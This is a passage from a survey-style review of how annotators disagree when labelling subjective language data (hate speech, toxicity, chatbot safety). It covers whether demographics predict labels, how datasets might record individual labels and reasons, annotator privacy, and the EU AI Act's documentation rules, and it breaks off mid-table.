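Models tend to do well where people agree. The language models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 matched the majority label on about 90% of the sentence pairs with the most agreement and about 50% of those with the least. The lower figure is a poor measure of the models' ability, because the majority label is close to arbitrary when people are almost evenly split.

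Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, scored models one way on questions where annotators agreed and another way on questions where they disagreed. They tested six models that can process video, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 VL family, on 300 TikTok posts that the platform had removed. The posts related to a 2024 state election in Saxony. Annotators answered five questions about each post. They agreed well on whether it was political (an alpha of 0.81) and whether it concerned Saxony (0.74), but less well on whether it was entertaining (0.55), intolerant (0.48) or thought-provoking (0.38).

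On the two agreed questions, Ruiz and colleagues compared the models with the majority label. The best F1 scores were 0.95 for politics and 0.84 for Saxony. On the three disputed questions, they ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the share of annotators who had said yes. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the two shares, so lower is better. On intolerance, the medium-sized model in each family did better than the largest (0.17 against 0.31 for Gemma, and 0.12 against 0.20 for Qwen). Ruiz and colleagues concluded that medium-sized models often reflect human disagreement better. The evidence is mixed, because the largest Qwen model was the best in its family on the other two disputed questions.

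Most of the models seem to have reflected the disagreement poorly. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25 at worst, because the squared gap between 0.5 and any share is never larger than that. On the entertainment question, all six models did worse, scoring between 0.26 and 0.38. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them overconfident, so they repeat the same answer where people are divided.

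The results do not show that models do worse on disputed questions than on agreed ones, because the two sets use different measures. They also do not show what kind of disagreement the models failed to reflect, because a low alpha can have several causes.

### Why a dataset rarely shows the shares

Most datasets have only three to five labels per item, which is too few to tell a clear item from a divided one. Suppose everyone agrees that a post is hateful, but each annotator accidentally gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Three annotators will then split two to one on 27% of such posts (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³), making those posts look disputed. If people are instead evenly divided about a post, three annotators will still be unanimous 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), making the post look clear.

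Even when five annotators agree on a label, others may not. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) reports that new annotators disagreed on the labels for 12 sentence pairs that the original annotators had labeled unanimously. Annotators also gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of cases, which label counts cannot reveal.

A rare answer is not necessarily a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked their annotators' labels by how few of the 100 ChaosNLI workers had chosen them. The annotators later rejected only 35 of the 100 rarest labels. Deleting those 100 labels would therefore have removed more defensible labels than errors.

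Fatigue and unclear instructions can also look like differences of opinion. If a tired annotator answers "not hateful" to everything late in a session, the labels resemble those of someone reluctant to call anything hateful. Similarly, if the guidelines define hate speech as an "attack", some annotators might count only threats of violence while others include insults. They would disagree on item after item and give the same answers a month later, which would pass the test for difference of opinion even if they all held the same views about insults. Asking annotators for their reasons would reveal the misunderstanding, but few datasets record reasons.

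The published estimates don't transfer easily to other datasets, so a requester can't use them to tell how much of the disagreement in a new hate speech dataset is error. Researchers chose ChaosNLI's inference pairs, and the items in VariErr and in the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, because people disagreed about them. The estimates also depend on the task. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that pure error explains less than a quarter of the disagreements when people choose which of two AI answers they prefer.

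Chew and colleagues recommend having several annotators label the same items, having them repeat some of their judgments later, and recording information about the annotators. Few researchers have annotators repeat judgments. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported whether annotators gave the same answers when asked again. A requester who cannot afford to have a whole dataset relabeled could have the original annotators relabel a small random sample a few weeks later and explain any answers that changed.

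## Whether an annotator's identity explains the labels they give

Some disagreement remains after annotators have corrected their slips and agreed on what an item means, because people hold different opinions. Many researchers try to explain those opinions by the annotators' race, gender, age, country or politics. If identity does explain labels, a requester who hires mostly young white Americans will get a dataset that reflects that group's views, whether or not the requester intended it.

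The idea that identity explains labels combines three claims:

1. Groups of annotators give different labels on average.
2. Knowing which group someone belongs to helps predict that person's label.
3. Members of some groups judge certain items more accurately because of what they have lived through.

Two groups of annotators can give different labels on average even if group membership is a weak predictor of any one member's labels. Neither fact would show that one group's labels are better, so each claim needs its own evidence.

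### Differences between group averages

African American English is a family of dialects common among Black Americans, and some of its phrases look rude to outsiders. "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective, a publicly available toxicity detector, scored the first at 95% and the second at 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in human labels in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, annotators were more likely to call a tweet offensive the closer its vocabulary was to African American English (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on those labels wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users.

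These results concern the people who wrote the tweets. Sap and colleagues did not compare annotators by race, so their figures cannot show that Black annotators would have labelled the tweets differently.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compared how offensive white and Black annotators found posts in African American English. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, of which five were in the dialect, five contained swear words and five expressed prejudice against Black people. The researchers expected white annotators to find the dialect more offensive, but the two groups did not differ significantly. The study could have missed a small difference, because it included only five posts in the dialect and only 13% of participants were Black.

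Participants' beliefs predicted their ratings of the prejudiced posts much better than their race did. One questionnaire measured how far participants denied racial inequality or resented minorities, and the higher they scored on it, the less racist they found the posts (a correlation of −0.57). Black participants rated the same posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

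The strong correlation is partly to be expected, because the questionnaire and the label partly measure the same opinion. One of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and someone who thinks racism is no longer a serious problem will tend to agree with it. The correlation also uses each person's average over five posts, which removes some of the chance variation in single labels.

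Most datasets have too few labels per item to compare groups reliably. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected far more labels per item, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the dataset, 104 Americans of varied race, gender and age each judged all 350 conversations. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the Black raters, 70% called this conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters.

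Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed the full dataset of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. Race had no clear effect on its own after they accounted for gender, age and education, but some combinations of race and gender did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were less likely to. A study that put all Asian women in one category could have averaged out these differences and found no effect. The groups were small, however, with only 24 East Asian raters, men and women combined.

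Ratings also vary with where annotators live. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of English social media comments on a five-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania to 1.19 in the Arab countries, and 25 of the 28 pairs of regions differed significantly. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

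In a study this large, though, even small differences are statistically significant. Region explained 0.7% of the variance in ratings and country another 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. The participants all read English well, which may make them more alike across countries than the general populations are, so the figures may understate how much countries differ.

Davani and colleagues suspected that moral values explained some of the individual differences, so they gave everyone a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of these, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), partly accounted for the regional gaps. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for purity.

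This study is weaker evidence than Xu and Jurgens suggest when they cite it to show that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. A country's average care score had a larger estimated effect (0.27) than an individual's departure from that average. The country estimate was not statistically significant, but that may be only because there were so few countries. The study shows convincingly that people within a country disagree a great deal, but the individual effect of 0.14 points is too small to explain most of that disagreement.

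### Why a group's average says little about one person

A clear difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting what an individual will say. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B judge whether a joke is offensive:

| | Offensive | Not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 70 | 30 |
| **Group B** | 55 | 45 |

The gap of 15 percentage points is statistically significant, but knowing people's groups doesn't make guesses about their individual answers more accurate. Without knowing the group, the best guess for each person is "offensive", which is right for 125 of the 200 people, or 62.5%. That is still the best guess for members of both A and B, so knowing the group changes only how confident each guess should be.

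The share of variance that group membership explains is also small. Each group's rate is 0.075 away from the overall rate of 0.625, so the share is

0.075² / (0.625 × 0.375) = 0.024

or 2.4%. Treating a group's average as a description of its members is known as the ecological fallacy. Anyone who assumed that a member of A found the joke offensive would be wrong 30% of the time.

The gap still matters to a requester who uses majority votes. If three members of A judge the joke, the chance that at least two call it offensive is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. For three members of B, it is 57%. Voting widens the gap from 15 points to 21, so the choice of annotators can change many gold labels even when identity poorly predicts any one annotator's label.

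Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well the information that datasets recorded about annotators explained their labels for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Across ten sets of labels, this information explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. For comparison, similar information explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

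The comparison with voting is a little unfair because the election survey recorded people's attitudes and behaviour, whereas seven of the ten labelling datasets recorded only basic facts such as age and gender. Hu and Collier's method also assumes that a characteristic shifts a person's ratings by the same amount for every text. In the study by Sap and colleagues, people who scored high on the racism questionnaire rated prejudiced posts as less racist but posts in African American English as slightly more racist. A model that pools all the posts averages these opposite effects. This may be one reason annotators' characteristics, including attitudes, explained only 4.5% of the variance in a dataset from that study.

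Hu and Collier then tested whether language models could use the same information by describing each annotator to a model and asking it to predict that person's label. The description slightly improved GPT-4's predictions about irony but slightly worsened those for the dataset on racist and vulgar posts. Newer models may make better use of such descriptions, but they can't recover information that the descriptions lack.

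For some tasks, researchers have not found even an average difference. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Biester and colleagues, who found no significant differences between men and women in four labelling tasks. These included judging how similar two words are and whether one sentence follows from another, where there is little reason to expect men and women to disagree.

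Orlikowski and colleagues studied toxic comments, a more promising subject, using about 112,000 labels from 5,002 Americans. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits from that person's own labels, about 22 on average. They added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they built versions that assigned annotators to groups at random.

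The model predicted labels no better with real groups than with random ones. For women's labels, it scored an F1 of 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups. The differences were not significant for any of the four characteristics. In 2025, Orlikowski and other colleagues reached a similar conclusion about large language models. Training on annotators' demographics improved predictions, but mostly because the models learned to recognise individual annotators.

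These experiments show that demographics add little once a model has seen how a person labels, but demographics may still help a model predict the labels of someone whose labels it hasn't seen. The same caution applies to the chatbot ratings. Homan and colleagues explained 58.8% of the variance by allowing for how strict each rater was and how risky each conversation was. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60.4%, but a small increase is expected because a rater's strictness already includes any effect of her race or age. When the model left out individual raters and conversations, the added variables explained about 28%. That figure is hard to interpret because the phases used different raters and partly different conversations, and phase was associated with the largest differences.

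Identity can also predict labels well for particular items. In the lynching conversation, guessing "unsafe" for all 48 Black and white raters would have been right for 25 of them, while guessing "unsafe" only for the Black raters would have been right for 32. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gain would usually be smaller, but Orlikowski and colleagues expect group information to help more when the content is about those groups.

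### What predicts labels better than demographics

If demographics are a weak guide, a requester might do better to ask annotators about their lives. Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, tested this with a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The data contained 212,000 verdicts by 13,000 commenters. A model had to predict each verdict from the description of the dispute and up to five other comments by the same person. The researchers varied which comments it received:

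| Comments supplied | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Five at random | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Disclosing experiences | 66.7% | 56.1 |
| Disclosing attitudes | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Disclosing relationships | 67.8% | 56.0 |
| Disclosing demographics | 67.4% | 58.6 |
| The five most similar to the dispute | 71.4% | 62.6 |

F1 is the more informative column because about 70% of the verdicts favoured the poster, so a model could have been right that often by always siding with the poster, without learning anything about the commenters. By F1, disclosures of experience barely helped, and demographic disclosures did hardly better than five random comments. The most similar comments helped most, and three quarters of them fit none of the four categories of disclosure. Many were probably the commenter's opinions about comparable disputes.

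This is weak evidence against the importance of experience. The category consisted of statements about hobbies, possessions and work, such as owning five cats. Owning cats probably doesn't affect how someone judges a quarrelling couple, though a painful divorce may well. The researchers also found the statements by matching phrases, and a quarter of the matches they checked were not clean disclosures.

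Political identity predicts annotators' labels better than demographics do when the subject is political. Sirotkina tested how well a classifier could predict, from an image alone, whether different groups of Americans would judge it differently. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier reached 68.7% for Democrats and Republicans and 78.9% for liberals and conservatives, but only 50% to 58% for demographic divisions such as gender, age and income.

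The demographic differences changed direction with the topic. Women gave higher ratings than men to 76% of the images about guns, while men gave higher ratings to 78% of those about LGBTQ+ subjects. The differences were also hard to measure. When Sirotkina split the respondents into halves and calculated each image's gap between men and women in each half, the two sets of gaps correlated at only 0.20, compared with 0.74 for the gap between the parties.

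She then used a model that accounted for each respondent's overlapping characteristics. Accuracy rose to 68.9% for age and 62.0% for gender, though income still predicted nothing. Among women alone, the classifier predicted the divide between Democrats and Republicans with 82.0% accuracy. So age and gender have some influence on how people see political images, but a model that considers one characteristic at a time can easily miss it. All of these figures measure differences between groups, not how well identity predicts one person's rating.

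In both studies, the best predictors were closely related to the judgment being predicted. Someone's opinion of one dispute predicts their opinion of the next well, but it doesn't explain why they hold either. Demographics predict less well, but they could explain more if researchers learned how growing up in a particular group shapes people's opinions. A requester who only wants accurate predictions should therefore collect more labels from each annotator, but finding out whose views a dataset contains still requires knowing who the annotators were.

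### Whether experience makes someone a better judge

Members of a community sometimes know things that outsiders don't, as standpoint theory would lead us to expect. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. An insider might recognise a song lyric that a graduate student would mistake for a threat.

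In 2016, Zeerak Talat, who then published as Zeerak Waseem, compared labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowd workers. The activists were less likely to label tweets as hate speech, and classifiers trained on their labels performed better. This suggests that the activists applied the category more carefully but, as with the intensive care consultants in Glasgow, does not prove that they judged better. Any advantage may have come from studying hate speech rather than from being targeted by it.

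Relevant experience can make raters either more or less likely to label a post toxic. Homan and colleagues describe a study of 17,280 raters in which LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to call posts toxic, while people who often saw others being harassed were less likely to. The LGBTQ+ raters may have noticed harm that others missed, or the raters who often saw harassment may have learned to tell serious abuse from ordinary rudeness. We can't tell from the labels alone which group judged better.

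Agreement within a group cannot show that the group is more accurate than another, because people who agree may all be making the same mistake. In the chatbot data, the group with the highest agreement also depended on the statistic used. Latine raters agreed with one another most by one statistic, and white raters did by two others. To show that one group is more accurate, a researcher needs a standard that does not come from either group's labels.

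The meaning of a post can sometimes show that a label is wrong. An annotator who takes the African American English sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" for an insult has misunderstood it. A researcher could ask annotators to paraphrase such posts and ask the writers which annotators understood them. If Black annotators did better, that would be evidence that they were more accurate and didn't just have a different opinion. But anyone who knows the dialect would have this advantage, and many Black Americans do not use it. Requesters would therefore do better to test annotators' knowledge of the dialect than to recruit by race. Testing would also avoid the privacy risks of storing people's racial identity.

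Researchers can also check whether annotators change their labels when they learn more. In their 2019 study, Sap and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,351 tweets, and told some of them when a tweet was probably in African American English. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer to whether such a tweet could offend anyone was 0.55 without this information and 0.44 with it. The uninformed workers may have misread the tweets, but Sap and colleagues point out that people may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The instructions named the dialect without explaining the phrases, and naming it did not significantly change how offensive the workers personally found the tweets. A stronger test would be to explain each phrase and check whether outsiders withdrew their labels while speakers of the dialect kept theirs.

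Some labels are forecasts, so later events can show which annotators were right. For example, if annotators judge whether a post will lead to violence, researchers can later check whether it did. Few labels about offensiveness can be checked this way.

Expert opinion is another common standard. Each of the 350 chatbot conversations has a gold label from a specialist in trust and safety, the field that protects users from harm. These labels differed from the raters' majority view in 34% of cases, mostly because the specialists called a conversation unsafe and the raters did not. Homan and colleagues also used in-house ratings of how harmful each conversation was. As the rated harm rose from benign to extreme, Indigenous raters' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% to 53%, while white raters' chance rose by 11 points.

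The study included only ten Indigenous raters, too few to conclude that Indigenous raters are better at recognising harm. The gold labels are also open to question as a standard, because the specialists who supplied them write the guidelines for the company's raters. Someone who agrees with these specialists has a good sense of what the company considers safe, which is useful to the company but does not establish that its idea of safety is correct.

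Some questions, such as whether a joke degrades people, may have no independent standard for the right answer, even when everyone understands the words and the context. The judgment of the people the joke targets may still deserve more weight, because they have to live with the consequences. This argument is about fairness and would hold even if their judgment were no more accurate than anyone else's.

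A requester can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a more precise question. If the label should record whether a post would offend Black readers, Black readers' reactions are the right evidence by definition. But the requester would need to ask many of them. Thirty percent of the Black raters did not call the lynching conversation unsafe, so a requester who hired only one Black annotator would have had about a three in ten chance of recording a view that most of the group did not share.

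## Recording disagreement and annotator identity in a dataset

Homan and colleagues could compare how Black and white raters judged the lynching conversation because the dataset's makers had kept every rater's answers and asked about race. But Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, found that the most common practice is to publish one merged label per item. Someone who downloads such a dataset cannot tell whether the annotators disagreed or who disagreed with whom.

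### One post, recorded in full

Suppose three annotators apply Twitter's policy to the invented post "Journalists are vermin, the lot of them". A requester who kept everything might store the following record, in which the annotators are invented too:

| | Annotator K7 | Annotator P2 | Annotator R5 | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label** | Offensive | Offensive | Hate | Offensive |
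| **Label three weeks later** | Offensive | Neutral | Hate | – |
| **Confidence (1 to 5)** | 5 | 2 | 5 | – |
| **Reason** | Dehumanising, but the policy doesn't protect journalists | Rude, possibly a joke | People who call a group vermin want it hurt | – |
| **Age and gender** | 25–34, woman | 45–54, man | 35–44, woman | – |
| **Relevant experience** | None | None | Worked as a reporter | – |
| **"People take offence too easily" (1 to 5)** | 2 | 4 | 1 | – |

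The requester would also note that the annotators used version 1.2 of the guidelines, and that the lead researcher reviewed the post because one annotator chose "hate". The researcher kept the majority label because the policy does not protect occupations.

If a dataset includes each annotator's labels, later users can choose their own rule for combining them. A different rule can change many gold labels, as Liartis and colleagues' lenient and severe rules did. Users who have only the gold labels must accept the original requester's rule.

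To show whether R5 often dissents, the dataset needs an annotator identifier that stays the same across items, as well as the share of each label (two thirds "offensive", one third "hate"). If R5 chose "hate" for every attack on an occupation, she probably reads the rule differently from her colleagues, whereas scattered dissents would look more like slips. Latent-truth models also need the identifier to estimate each person's error rates. A random code, new for each dataset, is safer than a labelling platform's worker number, which could link someone's answers across unrelated projects.

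P2 had little confidence in his label and changed it three weeks later, so treating his answer as a settled opinion would be a mistake. Confidence scores are easy to collect, but some people rarely admit to doubt, and a 2 is stronger evidence of doubt when it comes from an annotator who usually gives 5s.

The reasons show that the other two, K7 and R5, both thought the post was vicious but disagreed about whether the policy covered it. A requester enforcing Twitter's policy would conclude that R5 had misapplied it. As with guideline-centred annotation, the reasons would also let the requester update the labels if it later extended the policy to occupations.

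Under the extended policy "hate" would be correct, so without the version number the difference between the old and new labels would look like inconsistent annotation. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) warn in *CrowdWorkSheets*, a framework for documenting crowdsourced labels, that labels can go out of date when slang, legal definitions or medical standards change.

Answers about age, race or attitudes can show whose views a dataset over-represents. They also allow a partial correction, which Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing from survey research. Say 80 of 100 annotators are under 40 and 60 of those call a post toxic, while only 5 of the 20 older annotators do. The raw share is 65%. If half of the platform's users are over 40, weighting the two age groups equally gives

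0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%

The correction assumes that older annotators resemble older users, which may be false if only unusual people in their sixties do crowd work. It also needs many annotators. R5's experience as a reporter may explain her answer, but one former reporter cannot show how reporters in general would label the post.

### How much of the record requesters publish

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail that a dataset can include: only the merged label, the share of annotators who chose each label, every annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier, or those labels together with information about the annotators. They urge dataset creators to publish the individual labels and let users decide whether to merge them, but to include information about annotators only if they can do so responsibly.

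To find out what information is lost when labels are merged, they compared each annotator's labels with the majority labels in three datasets. In one about emotions, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on whether a text expressed disgust. Agreement was also very low for about a third of the 1,481 annotators in a dataset about sentiment. Agreement was this low even though each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, which should have raised it. But disgust is probably a rare category, which lowers kappa, and some of the outliers may have been careless.

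The sentiment dataset also recorded race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. The researchers reported that this gap was statistically significant and found no significant difference between men and women or between political groups. The racial gap is weak evidence of unfair treatment because it is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), and because the reported test implies about 2,390 scores, many more than the dataset's 1,481 annotators. Outsiders can raise such doubts only when a dataset includes the individual labels.

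Some requesters release more detailed labels after a dataset is first published. According to Xu and colleagues, HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset of people's ratings of AI models' answers, originally gave only the mean of five annotators' scores, and a later update added the individual scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 2, 4, 4 have the same mean, although the annotators all find the first answer mediocre and disagree about the second. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis that found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset, MultiPref.

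### Documents that describe the whole dataset

Other proposals ask requesters to explain how they made a dataset, whether or not they release the individual labels. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed "data statements" for collections of language. A data statement records why the makers chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts use, who wrote or spoke them, and who annotated them, including the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and relevant training. In the same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" for datasets of every kind, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records who created and funded the dataset, how they collected and labelled the data, what uses the dataset suits and who will maintain it.

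Díaz and colleagues thought crowdsourced labels needed more specific questions. *CrowdWorkSheets* contains 25, covering each stage from writing the task to maintaining the dataset. Requesters must state what they assumed about annotators, which perspectives they favoured or screened out, what they paid, how the individual answers relate to the final labels, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data. Pay and platform rules belong in the record because they affect the answers. In a survey Díaz and colleagues cite, 94% of crowd workers had done work that was rejected or unpaid. Workers who fear this may guess at what the requester wants.

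Their worked example, an imaginary dataset of 20,000 tweets labelled for toxicity, shows how such answers help a later user. The imaginary team recruits people who have experienced online harassment and expects them to call more tweets toxic than others would. It also rejects anyone who fails to flag several tweets it considers plainly toxic. Labels from these annotators might suit a tool for protecting targets of abuse, but they would be a poor estimate of what the public finds toxic, and a user without the document could easily mistake them for one.

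*CrowdWorkSheets* does not cover who wanted the dataset or who chose the labels. The record that Miceli and colleagues propose would include both, along with who settled disputes. For the post about journalists, it would show that the dataset was made for a study of Twitter's enforcement, that the labels came from Twitter's policy, and that the lead researcher settled disputes. These facts explain more about why the post was labeled "offensive" than the three annotators' ages do.

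The requester fills in all these documents and can be vague. The documents also describe annotators as a group. A user may learn that half of the annotators were women, but would need the individual records to find out whether women labelled a given post differently.

### Keeping the arguments as well as the labels

When annotators settle a disagreement by discussing it, a written record of the discussion is more useful than a vote. Social scientists who analyse interviews have long worked this way. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares their methods with those in 101 papers on labelling subjective text. The social scientists usually devise the categories themselves, apply them, discuss their differences and revise the categories as they go. Crowd workers receive a fixed list from someone else, and if no label fits, they can often only choose "unsure" or "neutral".

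Wan and colleagues recommend letting annotators add labels in their own words, asking them to explain their choices, and paying them for the extra thought. They also suggest asking annotators about their experiences, values and beliefs, which most labelling projects do not record. They accept that a requester who needs only basic labels may find this unnecessary.

Wikibench, which Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues presented in 2024, applies a similar idea to Wikipedia. Volunteer editors label changes to articles, for instance as damaging or harmless, and debate the difficult cases in public. The dataset keeps each editor's label alongside the label the group settles on, so a user can tell an easy consensus from a contested one. In a field study, the editors also refined the definitions of the labels and decided what the dataset should include, choices that the requester normally makes.

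Wikipedia is an unusually good setting for having annotators discuss their disagreements, because its editors already resolve disputes by public argument and are affected by any software built on the labels. Crowd workers paid by the item, by contrast, lose money when they spend time arguing. Discussion can also produce false agreement if people defer to the most confident or senior person in the group. A requester can guard against this by recording everyone's label before and after the discussion.

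### What researchers and AI companies disclose

Researchers still document much less than these proposals would require. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' survey of research papers, guidelines were available for only about a third of the tasks. Without guidelines, even a full set of individual labels is hard to interpret.

The companies that build large language models train them partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, but they have become less open about the annotators who make these judgments. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six series of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how the company hired and trained annotators and whether it published their judgments. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information).

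The early reports on three of the six series, GPT, Claude and Llama, were informative. Some described groups of about 30 to 40 annotators, mostly under 35 and highly educated. OpenAI published its full guidelines in 2022, and Anthropic published excerpts from its own along with the preference data. Later reports on the same series gave little or no such information, and the reports on Gemma and Qwen did not describe how their makers chose annotators. The audit covers models released up to August 2025.

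Xu and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that companies virtually stopped describing annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. The change was slightly more gradual, since Meta's 2023 report on Llama 2 still described tests of annotators' reading, writing and grasp of the guidelines, though it omitted how many annotators there were and who they were.

Chalkidis suggests several explanations for companies' silence. Companies may want to protect a competitive advantage, may have lost interest in the subject as they turned to reasoning and software agents, may have had nothing new to report, or may now rely mainly on text and judgments produced by AI models. Public documents are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and companies may keep detailed records that they don't publish. Chalkidis also objects that the silence hides the labour involved, much of which, according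 to journalists, companies outsource to poorer countries.

Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding the labels than for withholding a description of the annotators. Millions of human judgments are expensive to collect, and a rival could train a model on them. A rival would probably gain less from learning, for example, that most of the annotators were American graduates in their twenties.

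### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will require some developers to document their labelling, though mostly not in public. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and requires developers to manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, this includes annotation, labelling and aggregation, and "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data measure and represent. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the intended purpose.

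The wording about assumptions could be the most useful part. A developer that used health care costs as a stand-in for illness in a high-risk system would have to state that assumption, and an auditor could then ask whether equally sick patients have the same costs.

Article 10 does not mention annotators' identities or disagreements, require developers to keep individual labels, or specify whether a dissenting label is an "error". A developer could therefore probably comply by keeping only gold labels, if it documented how it produced them and dealt with likely biases. *Annex IV* (2024), which lists the technical documentation that developers must prepare, includes labelling procedures "where relevant". This documentation is for the authorities, so later users of a dataset may never see it.

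None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. *Article 113* of the amended Act confirms the earlier date for the section that contains Article 10. The annex does not list content moderation, so a classifier that removed the post about journalists would normally fall outside these rules.

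The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared. Developers therefore have little official guidance on what counts as an adequate account of labelling.

### Privacy, identity categories and expense

The more a dataset records about its annotators, the easier they are to identify. The sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed included one non-binary annotator, two Middle Eastern annotators and four who were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Anyone who knew that a non-binary friend had taken part could pick out that friend's labels (annotators gave 40 each on average) and any other answers stored under the same identifier. Revealing someone's sentiment labels may be harmless, but revealing which racist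 jokes they found acceptable could lose them a job.

Removing rare answers does not solve the problem, because common answers become rare in combination. Two genders, five age bands, six racial categories, four levels of education and three political positions make 720 combinations. If 1,481 annotators were spread evenly, there would be about two per combination. People are not spread evenly, so many annotators would be the only person with their combination.

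Prabhakaran and colleagues left groups of fewer than 50 people out of their comparison because they had too little data. This was statistically sound, but it meant that the annotators who were easiest to identify had disclosed their group membership without getting a group result. A requester who can recruit only one or two members of a group should consider whether to ask about that identity at all.

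The team in Díaz and colleagues' worked example tries to prevent anyone from linking annotators' answers to their demographic details, and publishes only statistics about the group. This protects the annotators, but outsiders cannot check whether men and women labelled the tweets differently. A compromise is to publish the individual labels under random codes and give the personal information only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone. Requesters should explain any such arrangement before the work starts, because annotators who later withdraw their data cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

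European law is another obstacle because it specially protects information about race, political opinions, religion, health and sexual orientation. The amended AI Act allows developers to process such information to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. It keeps the safeguards of the original Article 10, including the ban on passing the information to others. The permission is therefore unlikely to cover a public dataset that lists each annotator's race, so the requester would need another legal basis, such as the annotators' explicit consent.

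Questions about identity also have their own label taxonomy. An annotator who must choose a race from an American list is in much the same position as the people whose faces the annotators in Sofia classified, although she answers for herself. Broad options such as "Asian" can also hide differences like those in Homan and colleagues' data. A single list may not work across countries either. The team in the worked example recruits in several regions and cannot easily set targets for racial diversity.

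Letting annotators describe themselves in their own words would be more accurate than using broad categories, which describe people badly, but it would also make them easier to identify. A requester can sometimes ask directly about the relevant experience, as with knowledge of a dialect. For the post about vermin, "Have you worked as a journalist?" is a more relevant and less sensitive question than one about race.

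Expense is a weak justification for discarding individual labels, because the requester has already paid for them and storing them costs almost nothing. Collecting annotators' reasons for their labels can be expensive, however. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label each of 540,000 tweets. If every annotator had spent 20 seconds explaining each label, the explanations would have taken 9,000 hours and cost between 45,000 and 216,000 dollars at the rates the project paid. Since very few of the randomly chosen tweets were hateful, most of that money would have gone to explaining why ordinary tweets are not hate speech. The requester could instead ask for reasons only when annotators disagree and for a small random sample of the other tweets, to catch cases in which annotators agree for different reasons.

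## Training and testing models on labels that disagree

A developer whose dataset includes every annotator's labels still has to decide what a model should learn from them. The usual target is the majority label. Other methods predict how annotators split, how each of them would answer, or what a panel chosen by the developer would decide, and they need more detailed data:

| Method | What the model predicts | What the dataset must contain |
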